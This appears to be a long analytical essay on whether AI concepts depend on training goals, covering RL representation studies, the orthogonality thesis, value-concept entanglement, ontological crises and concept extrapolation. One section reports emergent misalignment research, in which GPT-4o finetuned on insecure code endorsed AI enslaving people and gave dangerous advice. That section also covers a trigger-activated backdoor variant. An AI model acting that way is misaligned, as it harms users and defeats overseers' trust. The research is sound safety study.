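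In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) show that a program's goal does not by itself determine its concepts. They trained two networks with almost identical designs to find the same target in the same maze, modelled on one that other researchers had built for mice. One network learned with DQN, the Atari program's method, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The other learned with PPO, which adjusts the choice of actions directly.

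A grid of four squares illustrates the difference. The agent starts at the bottom left and the target is at the top right. The other two corners are mirror images, each one step from the target. An agent that estimates future reward can treat them as the same. An agent that sorts squares by what to do next has to distinguish them, because it should go right from the top-left corner and up from the bottom-right corner.

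In the full maze, DQN gave similar representations to places that were equivalent in this mirrored sense, and PPO gave similar representations to places with the same best action. Both networks found the target reliably. The groupings were quite distinct, because only 5% of pairs of places with the same best action were mirror equivalents. DQN and PPO collect experience in different ways, which might have explained the result. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third network that estimated future reward like DQN but collected experience like PPO, and its groupings resembled DQN's.

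Here two systems with the same goal formed different groupings. The groupings depended on the quantity each network was trained to calculate, which a designer may choose for reasons unrelated to the goal. The choice also affected later learning. When Halvagal and colleagues moved networks from one Atari game to another, earlier training helped DQN more than PPO. It helped most between *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, which share a left-right symmetry, and did not help from *Space Invaders* to *Pong*, which has a top-bottom symmetry.

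### Reusing a narrow system for another purpose

*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) gives an example of how narrow training can discard information needed for a new goal. An agent on a three-by-three grid gets a reward for reaching the right-hand column. Moving right is always the best action, so the agent can represent all nine squares identically and still act perfectly. If the reward then moves to the middle column, this representation is useless, because the agent can't tell whether it is to the left or the right of the target. An agent that had learned to predict rewards would distinguish the three columns and could use the same representation for the new goal.

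MuZero's model, like the value-equivalent models Grimm describes, learns to predict rewards, good moves and future success, but not what the next screen will look like. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 such agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing *Breakout*. It then checked how well each agent's model predicted the rewards from different sequences of actions.

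The models were accurate a few steps ahead for the agent's usual behaviour, but less accurate further ahead and for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. He and colleagues also let the agents plan without their learned preference for familiar moves. In the pole task, this worked to some extent, though much less well than planning with a perfect model. In the other two tasks, it failed completely. This preference seems to keep MuZero's planning within the range where its model is reliable.

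He and colleagues changed the agent's behaviour but not its reward, so they didn't test whether the model could be used for a new goal. A model that can't evaluate unfamiliar ways of getting the same reward seems unlikely to do well with a different reward. But the model's errors may have come from a lack of experience rather than narrow concepts. Any model that has rarely seen a spacecraft fly sideways will be bad at predicting what happens next, even if its designers trained it to predict every detail of the screen.

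### Breadth of objective

Huh and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both groups of systems. Fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for one, so each extra task narrows the range a network can use. Predicting text amounts to a very large number of tasks, since the next word may depend on chemistry, grammar or a character's motives, while many different representations could work for a game with one score. Huh and colleagues therefore limit their hypothesis, accepting that a program that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

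This agrees with Berke and colleagues' finding that having many tasks favoured accurate perception. It also suggests that an agent with a narrow goal can use broad concepts. *CURL* (2020) describes a method for training part of a network on images alone, without information about the reward. In many environments, the resulting representation was good enough for an agent to learn the best behaviour. The main exception was a simulated cheetah, where leaving out the reward made performance much worse.

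Besides breadth, size and training data are possible explanations. Language models are much larger than the Atari program, and they learned from the internet instead of from a few games. Huh and colleagues think size helps because a larger network is more likely to find the best representation if there is one. They also think networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones more strongly. That tendency would be a standard rather than a goal. To measure the effect of breadth alone, researchers would have to vary the number of tasks while keeping the data and the design the same.

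One model can also group the same things in more than one way. Halvagal and colleagues described their maze to a large language model, either as a text diagram or as a list of connections. With both descriptions, the model's representations of places with the same best action were similar. Its representations of mirror-equivalent places were especially similar only with the diagram. Like the landscapers who grouped trees differently for different questions, a broad learner may have several groupings available, and how the task is described may affect which one appears.

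### Machine concepts and human ones

Even if machines agree with each other, their concepts might not resemble ours. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how people and language models balance compression against meaning. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids". This short summary keeps what the listener is likely to need. It also reflects her concerns, since a dog breeder might have remembered the breed. The paper's measures capture how efficiently a system groups its representations. The paper warns that they don't directly measure every aspect of human abstraction or reasoning, so a similar balance wouldn't prove that a model thinks as people do.

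*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) provides a more direct test. It reports that representations from models trained only to predict text could predict people's judgements and closely matched patterns of activity in the human brain. The paper concludes that much of human conceptual structure can be learned from language alone, without a body or senses.

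The match is weaker where concepts depend on the senses. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both several generations old, on 4,442 words. Both models were close to people on dimensions such as emotion, but less close on what things feel like or how people move when they use them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the improvement was linked to its additional training on images, though it extended to touch, which pictures don't convey directly.

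### Agreement inherited from people

All this evidence comes from models trained on data made by people, who wrote the text, took the photographs and chose what to put in the captions. A model that predicts human writing has to learn which plants people call weeds, even if nothing about the plants sets them apart. If human goals influenced our concepts, those goals also influenced the training data, so the models' match with human judgements doesn't show that the concepts come from the world rather than from those goals.

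Pictures partly reflect human interests. Photographers point their cameras at whatever interests them and usually put it near the middle. Even the study of colour has this problem, because engineers designed cameras to record the colour differences that human eyes can see. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect networks to share broad categories when their training data from the internet overlap. Huh and colleagues recognise a related bias among AI researchers, who often try to build systems that perform as people do and may therefore favour human-like designs.

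There is some evidence that captions and labels affect whether networks form the same concepts. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that vision networks trained on images with text had the most similar representations, whatever their design and training data. The paper suggests that these networks, and those trained on labelled images, learn specific categories. Since people supplied the text and labels, some of the similarity probably came from people.

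Philosophical critics add that models can agree with each other without agreeing with reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) allows a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models may converge on the statistical structure behind their observations, but warns that some of the apparent agreement may reflect chance correlations rather than a shared reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are becoming more alike, but denies that they could converge to a statistical model of reality as Huh and colleagues describe it. Neither criticism rules out that the world influences these representations. Nothing in random noise would lead a network to group one car with another.

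### An experiment that would separate the two

To find out how much of the agreement comes from people, researchers could train machines without any human text, labels or photographs. They might build a simulated forest with hundreds of kinds of mushroom and record a large amount of random exploration. Every network would have the same design and the same learning method, since Halvagal and colleagues found that the learning method affects groupings. The networks would also all learn from the same recordings, because agents that explored for themselves would see more of whatever their goals led them to.

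Some networks would learn only to find food and others only to find dye. Two further groups would each have hundreds of goals, with no goal shared between the groups. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with human descriptions of the mushrooms added to the recordings. For comparison, they could also ask people who had never seen the forest to sort the mushrooms.

If the two groups with many goals formed similar concepts without the descriptions, and these concepts also matched how people sorted the mushrooms, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to human writing. Human writing would be the better explanation if the networks became similar to people only after reading the descriptions. If the networks agreed with each other but not with people, that would suggest that the forest has a structure that we overlook because of our interests.

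The researchers would need to compare both broad and close neighbours, since agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the other. Pairs of networks with the same goals but different random starting points would show the most agreement to expect. To test boundaries as well as selection, the forest should include mushrooms with every level of poison, with no natural gap between safe and toxic. If networks with different goals still divided the mushrooms at the same level, their goals wouldn't explain the dividing point.

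A simulation can't remove human influence completely, because somebody has to decide which features the mushrooms have and which goals to try. Using recordings from sensors in a real forest would avoid the need to make up the mushrooms' features, although people would still have chosen the sensors.

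## Whether a mind's values can be separated from its concepts

Comparing two networks can show whether they group things in the same way, but not whether an engineer could replace one network's goals without changing its concepts. The easiest way to build a Friendly AI might be to let a machine learn about the world and then give it a goal. That would work best if goals and concepts were separate parts of a mind. If they aren't, changing a machine's goals might change how it understands the world, and further learning might change its goals.

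### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known case for separation is the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) proposed it in *The Superintelligent Will*, partly to counter the tendency to expect machines to share human goals. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so an extremely intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

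David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine wouldn't get new goals just by learning more. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

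Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and would presumably use that skill to schedule painful operations for Tuesdays.

The orthogonality thesis, that an agent with any level of intelligence can have any goal, has exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complex goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong accepts that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that the agent would need, say, twenty years each time it checked what it wanted. He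 argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

Anyone who denies this narrower claim has to believe that there is some goal no efficient machine could pursue, even if a society with huge resources and every reason to succeed spent a million years trying to design one. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe. He also describes idealised agents that maximise whatever reward signal they receive. A designer can give such an agent any measurable goal simply by connecting the goal to the signal, without changing the rest of the agent.

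The recipe requires a measurable goal. To reward an agent for making paperclips, a designer needs something that detects paperclips. Armstrong sets aside the problem of connecting a goal to things in the world. His argument is convincing once a detector exists, but a detector for "harm" might have to include a large part of a mind.

### Understanding without caring

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that a superintelligent machine might know what we want and not care. Its picture of the world would include what people value, just as it would include how volcanoes work, but its utility function wouldn't have to refer to either. He was replying to people who think that intelligence would solve the problem of values by itself. They argue that a machine too stupid to understand "be kind" is too stupid to be dangerous, and that if a machine does understand,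 we only have to tell it to be kind.

The programmers also can't use the finished machine's understanding when they write its first version. If they instructed it to become friendly as soon as it was clever enough to know what that means, they would still have to give it some test of friendliness, and it would follow that test even after it understood what they had meant. People are in a similar position with evolution. We know that sex is pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and we still use contraceptives.

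A successful con artist understands what his victims care about, which is a good argument that a mind can represent someone else's values without adopting them. It doesn't show that a mind's own values are separate from its own concepts, since the con artist's greed may still affect what he notices about people and how he sorts them.

### Goals inside a network of concepts

The case against separation starts from the claim that concepts get their meaning from other concepts. For example, a cat is a four-legged predator with a tail, a predator is an animal that hunts other animals for food, and explaining "animal" or "hunts" takes still more concepts. If no concept means anything in isolation, a programmer can't install a goal about human values in a machine that has no other concepts. Nobody could write out the whole network of concepts by hand, so the machine has to build it by learning,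 and it may reinterpret its goal along the way. The goal system and the store of knowledge could still be separate components, but the contents of one would depend on the contents of the other.

Concepts are also linked to the senses, which limits how far they can drift. A human eye, an infrared camera and a bat's echolocation each detect a cat differently, but the same animal causes all three impressions. A machine with new sensors could use that shared cause to find its old concept of a cat again. This would be harder for "person", because the machine would have to exclude mannequins, chatbots and answering machines but include people greatly changed by technology. No sensor can determine whether a computer copy of someone's mind counts as a person.

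Even if the network argument succeeds, it mainly shows that goals depend on concepts, not that concepts depend on goals. A machine with the concept of a cat could just as easily aim for fewer cats as for more.

The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a stronger claim in his essay *Ah Motiva 2*. He thinks a value is made up of many elements of a mind that also have other functions. A friendship, for example, includes habits of attention, such as noticing the friend in a crowd, as well as skills and memories that involve her. If someone lost everything he knew about his friend, he might still feel a rush of warmth on seeing her, but it would probably fade because nothing would draw him back into their old ways of being together.

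His other main example is picking up some blueberries. The circuits that control his hands have adapted to the task, his visual system picks out blueberries more readily than other people's do, and he remembers where the nearest ones are. Benson-Tilsen doubts that these are only tools serving a deeper value, because to like blueberries he has to know what they are, and he knows that through having seen and handled them. Different hands would have done just as well, but he needed something that did the same job. Valuing something requires being able to refer to it, which draws on much of the mind.

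A person who loves blueberries and a person dangerously allergic to them both need to recognise them quickly and remember where they are. The two may use mostly the same mental machinery to do this. The example therefore shows that values are entangled with the ability to refer, but much of that ability could serve the opposite value.

Benson-Tilsen considers whether human values are spread out among concepts only because of how humans came about, and whether a more tidily designed mind could keep its values separate. He answers "Maybe!" and is confident only that human values are spread out this way at present. He adds that people could partly change this, for example by writing down that someone is a good friend and storing the message somewhere they trust.

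He also describes a value that isn't spread through the mind. Someone may want a parliament to make decisions, even on issues that nobody has thought of yet. This value concerns procedure and doesn't affect most of the person's other ideas. A Friendly AI might have a similar goal, such as following the outcome of a fair process. But a parliament that can't understand a new technology may lose power to people who can, so even a procedural value has to be updated as new concepts appear.

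### What entanglement would take from the thesis

Whether entanglement between values and concepts matters depends on the version of the orthogonality thesis. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* uses two versions from Yudkowsky. The weak version is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong version adds that the existence of such an agent involves no difficulty or complication beyond what its goal requires.

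The weak version is hard to refute by pointing to entanglement. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, even though we don't care about paperclips for their own sake. So minds with quite different values can do the reasoning that a paperclip maximiser needs.

Taylor reads the strong version as a claim about the length of computer programs:

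length of the agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

Suppose that general intelligence takes a million lines of code, and that defining "person" from scratch takes 50,000. By this formula, an agent that protects people would need about 1,050,000 lines. But if the first million lines already include a concept of a person, the goal can refer to that concept and might need only a hundred more lines. Goals that reuse a mind's existing concepts need little extra code, so some combinations of mind and goal are more natural than others. Taylor thinks this contradicts the strong version.

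A defender of the strong version could reply that making some goals easier to specify doesn't make the others harder. Specifying an agent with an awkward goal would still take no more information than specifying its concepts and its goal separately, which may be all the strong version requires. But if training favours simple programs, as many researchers think, the goals that are easier to specify are more likely to appear.

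Taylor also argues that some parts of a mind are neither pure belief nor pure value. The forager's customers illustrate one of her reasons. The eater, who risks losing 10 to gain 1, accepts a mushroom only if the odds of poison are below 1 to 10. A pessimist who would lose only 1 from a toxic mushroom, but always believes the odds of poison are ten times higher than the eater thinks, would eat the same mushrooms. Someone who watched only their meals couldn't tell whether they differed in their beliefs, their values or both.

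Good records would show that far fewer mushrooms are toxic than the pessimist expected. But evidence can't settle every belief. Some mathematical statements, for instance, can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms. A reasoner can end up with almost any degree of confidence in them, although further thought will keep bringing that confidence into line with her other beliefs. Taylor calls such parts of a mind "oblique" because they change as the mind becomes more intelligent, but don't become the same in every mind. She suspects that human values are also oblique, since moral reflection changes what people say they value and how they act.

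In 2026, LessWrong users argued about whether such changes have a direction. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a blogger known as lumpenspace accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, but argues that we shouldn't expect a machine that keeps improving itself to keep a crude goal it picked up in training. To keep its goal, a paperclip maximiser would have to translate "paperclip" into each new theory of physics, go on caring about paperclips after learning that its goal was an accident, and hold off rivals that pursued only greater ability. He expects machines that value intelligence itself to have an advantage.

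Several readers replied that even the strong thesis is about what someone who fully understood intelligence could design, and doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition. They added that the difficulty of keeping a goal fixed while a machine improves itself is a standard reason for thinking AI alignment is hard, so lumpenspace was partly arguing for what his opponents already believed.

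They also discussed how often learning changes people's goals. Physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics, but losing or gaining a belief in God can change someone's goals a great deal. Entanglement between values and concepts would explain the difference, because a goal is most likely to change when the concepts it refers to change. Many religious goals refer to God, but nobody's taste in art refers to particles.

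lumpenspace admits that a machine with a crude goal might defeat all its rivals before competition could eliminate that goal, though he thinks it would still need great intelligence to stay in control. People on the other side can also claim too much. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that advocates of AI safety sometimes treat the theoretical possibility of an unfriendly AI as if it showed that one was likely.

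If values and concepts are entangled, engineers can't treat a goal as a part to attach to a finished mind, or assume that it will stay the same as the mind learns. But a highly intelligent machine could still understand people without caring about them. Entanglement doesn't particularly favor human values, because a machine's values would develop together with its own concepts, and these might be unlike ours.

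### Whether language models settled the old worry

Language models learn value-laden concepts such as harm from text, without anyone having to define them. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral judgements about 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average judgements. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than the advice in a well-known newspaper ethics column. Both models are now several generations old.

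The results are impressive for ordinary cases, but a model can match the average judgement and still be unreliable where people disagree, as they do about the frozen brain. Some of the scenarios may also have been in the training data, and readers may prefer advice because it is well written.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4's abilities should make Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares think alignment is easier than they had expected. Barnett summarises their reply as saying that they had never doubted an AI could understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them, or to pursue any chosen goal at all.

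Barnett agrees that they never thought understanding was the main problem. But he distinguishes understanding from value identification, which means having a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A machine might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer when someone asks about them. Barnett claims that engineers may soon be able to use such a model as that function, but not that the model cares about the answer.

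Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI's researchers had expected this to be hard. Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI and explained that the instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect AIs in the near future to fail so badly at a task like that. He also quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science.

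Barnett seems to be right about this. Language models have made it much less likely that an AI will misunderstand a request as badly as the broom did. They have also largely overcome the problem in "Magical Categories" of a machine that learns a concept from a few pictures. They did this roughly as Hibbard predicted, by learning from what people agree on.

But a function that gives good advice may not be safe as a goal. Suppose a model misjudges only one plan in a million. It would be an excellent adviser, but a powerful machine that used it to compare a billion plans would encounter about a thousand mistakes. If the model rated some of those plans too highly, the machine might well choose one of them. The paperclip lover's AI failed in a similar way. Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average person, but nobody has had to judge a billion plans for a machine searching for the highest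 score.

Language models also provide some evidence that values can be separated from concepts. A model trained only to predict text can continue a nurse's diary or a poisoner's confession, and writing either convincingly requires a concept of what harms people. The model can therefore use the same concept to write characters with opposite goals.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

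In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow task can affect its behavior far beyond that task, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. If a model's conduct were completely separate from its concepts, this training might have affected only that task.

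They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some of these, it said that AI should enslave people, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. In the version later published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues reported rates of up to about 50%.

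The flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same kind of code, but in these examples the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. The difference seems to be what the examples imply about the assistant, because only someone careless or malicious would give insecure code to an unsuspecting person. In another experiment, they trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions that contained the trigger, but hardly ever to questions without it.

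Researchers at OpenAI looked for an explanation inside the model by breaking its activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable theme. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour removed most of the misalignment.

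This looks more like turning a behaviour on than changing all the model's concepts, since a trigger can turn the behaviour on and a little training can turn it off again. The model presumably still represents what harms people, because it needs that information to give harmful advice. The change is only partial, since GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to the selected questions about four times out of five.

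The switch has such broad effects because of how the model groups things. A security flaw and a speech in favour of enslaving people have very little in common as pieces of text, but a bad character might produce either of them. The model seems to have learned this evaluative grouping from human writing, where villains tend to be bad in more than one way. (Philosophers who think that "cruel" has no factual shape would say that only an evaluation could hold such a group together.)

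Human evaluations therefore seem to be built into some of the model's concepts, while a partly separable switch affects whether it acts like a good character or a bad one. The switch may not be a final goal in Bostrom's sense, because nobody has shown that the model plans towards a particular outcome for its own sake.

Researchers could test this interpretation by asking a model to sort acts into harmful and harmless, then strengthening the toxic persona feature and asking again. If the model's advice changed but its sorting stayed the same, that would support the view that the feature is a switch separable from the model's concept of harm. If many acts moved from one group to the other, the feature would be changing the concept. A model playing a villain might give false answers, so the researchers would also have to check its internal representations.

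### Evaluation in the meaning of words

Austin Kozlowski and colleagues (2025) studied evaluation in language models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before a model processes them in context. A pair of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel" defines a direction in the embeddings. Other words' positions along such directions correlated highly with people's ratings of the same words. The directions also reduced to three main dimensions, including one from good to bad, that closely resembled the patterns Osgood found in human ratings in the 1950s.

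These directions overlap, so it is difficult to change one evaluation alone. If two directions meet at an angle θ, moving a word a distance t along the first also moves it

t × cos θ

along the second. For example, suppose that the cosine of the angle between "cruel to kind" and "ugly to beautiful" is 0.5. Moving a word two units towards "kind" would then also move it one unit towards "beautiful". Kozlowski and colleagues found side effects in proportion to this overlap. An engineer who wanted a model to think of surgeons as kinder might find that it also thought of them as better-looking.

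This is evidence that models' representations of ordinary words include evaluations, as people's do. But it concerns the meanings of words, not a model's goals. Representing "cruel" as a negative word would help even a misaligned model that recommends cruelty to predict what people will write.

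## How to give goals to an agent that forms its own concepts

Designers who want a machine to avoid cruelty, and not just to recognise it, have to give it a goal that refers to cruelty. They can state this goal only in their current concepts. But an intelligent machine keeps learning, and it may start to classify things in ways they never considered. A goal that seemed clear when they wrote it may then have several possible meanings, or none, in the machine's new concepts.

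Designers could stop the agent from changing its concepts, but de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that an agent with a fixed ontology isn't very powerful. They could also define the goal by the signals the agent receives, such as a number on a reward channel, because the possible signals stay the same however much the agent's picture of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory too, because designers want the agent to change the world. The reward is only a stand-in for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

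### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to concepts that its improved model of the world no longer contains. In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects. The agent has to work out what its goal now means before it can make any plans.

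His solution is to translate each state of the new model back into the old one. The translation can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond partly to several old ones:

value of a new state = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + p₃U₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the new state corresponds to the first old state, and U₁ is the value the original goal gave to that old state.

To find these probabilities, a program searches for translations in both directions that let each model be used in place of the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what will happen if it moves left. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate its position into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the answer back. The program tries to make the two answers as close as possible for every action, and does the same starting from the old model. It also tries to match the two models' predictions of what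 the agent will see.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The program matched each new end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle cell about equally with the old second and third. The right end was therefore worth 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

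This was the best result from ten runs. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and doesn't cover an agent that gets new senses or new ways of acting.

The translation would also cause a problem if the original goal had been to stand in the second cell. The new middle cell would then be worth about 0.5, only because of its position in the corridor. The designer might have thought it just as good as the second cell, or worthless, but the translation depends only on how the two models behave. This would be a serious drawback for a concept like "person". A frozen brain behaves much more like a corpse than like a living person, so a translation based on behaviour would probably give it a corpse's value, even if the designer would have wanted the agent to protect it.

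### Values in someone else's model

The agent in the corridor can at least consult its own old model. An AI meant to pursue a person's goals has to work with concepts in that person's head. John Wentworth described this difficulty in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*.

People value things beyond their own experiences. For example, a woman may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if she will never find out. She values the actual state of the world, but she describes it using things that she infers and can't directly observe, such as another person's happiness. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, rather than just wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do to help that person.

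Asking her to rank outcomes can go badly wrong. Suppose an AI shows her pictures of several possible worlds, some with a genocide in a distant country. She will rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but she may not notice a genocide when there are no such reports. The AI could conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. She could rank the AI's actions instead, but she would have to predict their effects, and some might fall outside her understanding of the world, as genetic engineering would have for a medieval farmer. Watching her behavior isn't enough either, because the AI can't learn from her choices how much she cares about people she will never affect.

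If the AI uses her model of the world, its predictions will be wrong wherever hers are, but if it uses a more accurate model, the things she cares about may not appear in it. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, her concepts correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

Wentworth is more optimistic about trees, because even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that it can learn about the others by examining one. But his later theorem on natural latents applies only if both agents make the same predictions, and an AI may not make the same predictions as someone who believes in ghosts.

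He thinks the conceptual difficulty lies in the pointers, not the values, but the ghost example suggests that the two are hard to separate. On learning that there are no ghosts, one person might stop caring about them, while another might decide that she really wanted respect for the dead. An AI might be able to predict both reactions, but comparing these people's models with its own wouldn't show that either reaction was right.

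### Judging new distinctions by old goals

Kaj Sotala asks what should happen to an agent's values when its concepts gain a new dimension. Often the values don't need to change. Children who learn that volume differs from height rarely have values that this discovery affects. If a new distinction affects an existing concept, as aircraft affected land ownership, he suggests that an AI should try different ways of redrawing the concept and choose the one that brings the most reward, as calculated with its old model.

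Suppose the forager learns that boiling destroys the poison in some toxic mushrooms. Her reward depends on whether she falls ill, and that criterion still applies, so she can extend "edible" to include those mushrooms once boiled. For her, "edible" was only a means to an end. Sotala's method seems less helpful when the new distinction affects the end itself. If an AI that values persons encounters a frozen brain for the first time, its old reward may not cover the case, or may produce a result that nobody intended.

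One reader objected that the designers would still have to choose an initial goal that works when the AI becomes far more intelligent. A reward for staying inside a box, for example, could have very bad results if the AI found an unexpected way to earn it. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem and said he didn't have a good answer. He had imagined giving the AI a kind of childhood, in which programmers would gradually increase its abilities while telling it what was good and bad. This would work only if AI progress were slow enough, and the programmers' values would strongly influence the result.

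Armstrong's concept extrapolation is meant for cases where an agent's goal becomes ambiguous. In his AXRP interview, he describes an AI that gets rewards for pictures labelled "happy". In its training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". The AI doesn't need to distinguish the expression from the word until it learns to change the writing and can put "happy" on a sad face. It should then notice that the expression and the word no longer always match, and generate several versions of its goal, such as one about faces and one about words. Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark for this ability.

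An AI could generate far too many versions. Armstrong gives the example of pictures of either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could sort these pictures equally well using any of hundreds of features, such as the upper-left curve of one zero. He suggests using unlabelled pictures to find which features are worth separating. If the AI later sees many pictures of a zero above a one, it should consider separate goals for the top and bottom digits. It can ignore features that never vary separately.

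This could help with the frozen brain. Everything in the AI's training examples that was cold and unresponsive would also have been beyond recovery. If the AI noticed that something could now be cold and unresponsive but still recoverable, it would know that its concept of a person had become ambiguous. It would still need some way to decide which version of the concept to use.

Armstrong thinks some concepts have one natural successor, while others have several. The everyday idea of heat led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the study of how warmth feels. He also sees votes for women as a fairly direct and successful extension of the moral concept in the statement that all men are created equal. But people who agree with him may do so partly because they approve of the result, and many of the statement's original supporters would have disagreed.

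Armstrong also has a partial reply to Yudkowsky's worry about smiles. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal that fits its training best is to produce more such videos. But the idea that there are real people who are sometimes happy also fits well, and is much simpler than most alternatives. If designers can find a way to rule out goals about the videos themselves, the AI may settle on something close to what they want. Armstrong says he strongly believes this but hasn't proved it. He finds it easy to construct toy examples in which extrapolation fails because there are too many options and a wrong choice would be too harmful. He thinks that whether human values are like this is mostly a question for experiment.

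### Learning people's concepts first

Concept extrapolation starts with an AI's own concepts and repairs them when they break down. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers must make sure that AI systems and people understand the world using similar concepts before they can even attempt to align values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) had already shown how an AI can misread someone's values if it misunderstands their concepts. For example, a pedestrian standing in a bike lane may seem to want a bicycle to hit him, unless the observer realises that he hasn't noticed the lane.

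Many researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a person wants from what she does. The usual method assumes that she understands her situation fully. Rane and colleagues instead infer her reward, R, and her understanding of the situation, C, at the same time:

P(R, C | her actions) is proportional to P(her actions | R, C) × P(R, C)

The experiment used three mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, but some had pale squares, called notches, that people could walk through. In one scenario, a person preferred the pink goal but didn't know about the notches. She reached the pink goal in one maze and settled for the yellow one in the other two, where she thought she couldn't reach the pink one. The usual method gave yellow as her preference with high confidence, while the joint method correctly gave pink. Of 100 human participants, 70% also correctly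 chose pink. In the other three scenarios, at least 98% of them correctly identified the preferred goal.

The joint method's answers correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the usual method, but these figures come from only four scenarios. Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse the usual method could perform. If γ is how much a reward is worth when it comes one step later, the limit is proportional to

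γ / (1 − γ)²

This is 90 if γ is 0.9 and 9,900 if γ is 0.99. So if the person's goals are long-term, even a small mistake about what she understands could lead to a very bad guess about what she wants.

The experiment is about selection because it depends on which features of the maze a person notices. The researchers told the program in advance which single concept the person might lack. They acknowledge that a real situation has countless features and that a model this simple would clearly be insufficient there.

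In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a machine learns values more easily if it groups things as people do. They give the example of a robot assistant that is penalized for stealing candy. If it shares its owner's idea of which actions are similar, it can avoid other harmful actions without trying them first.

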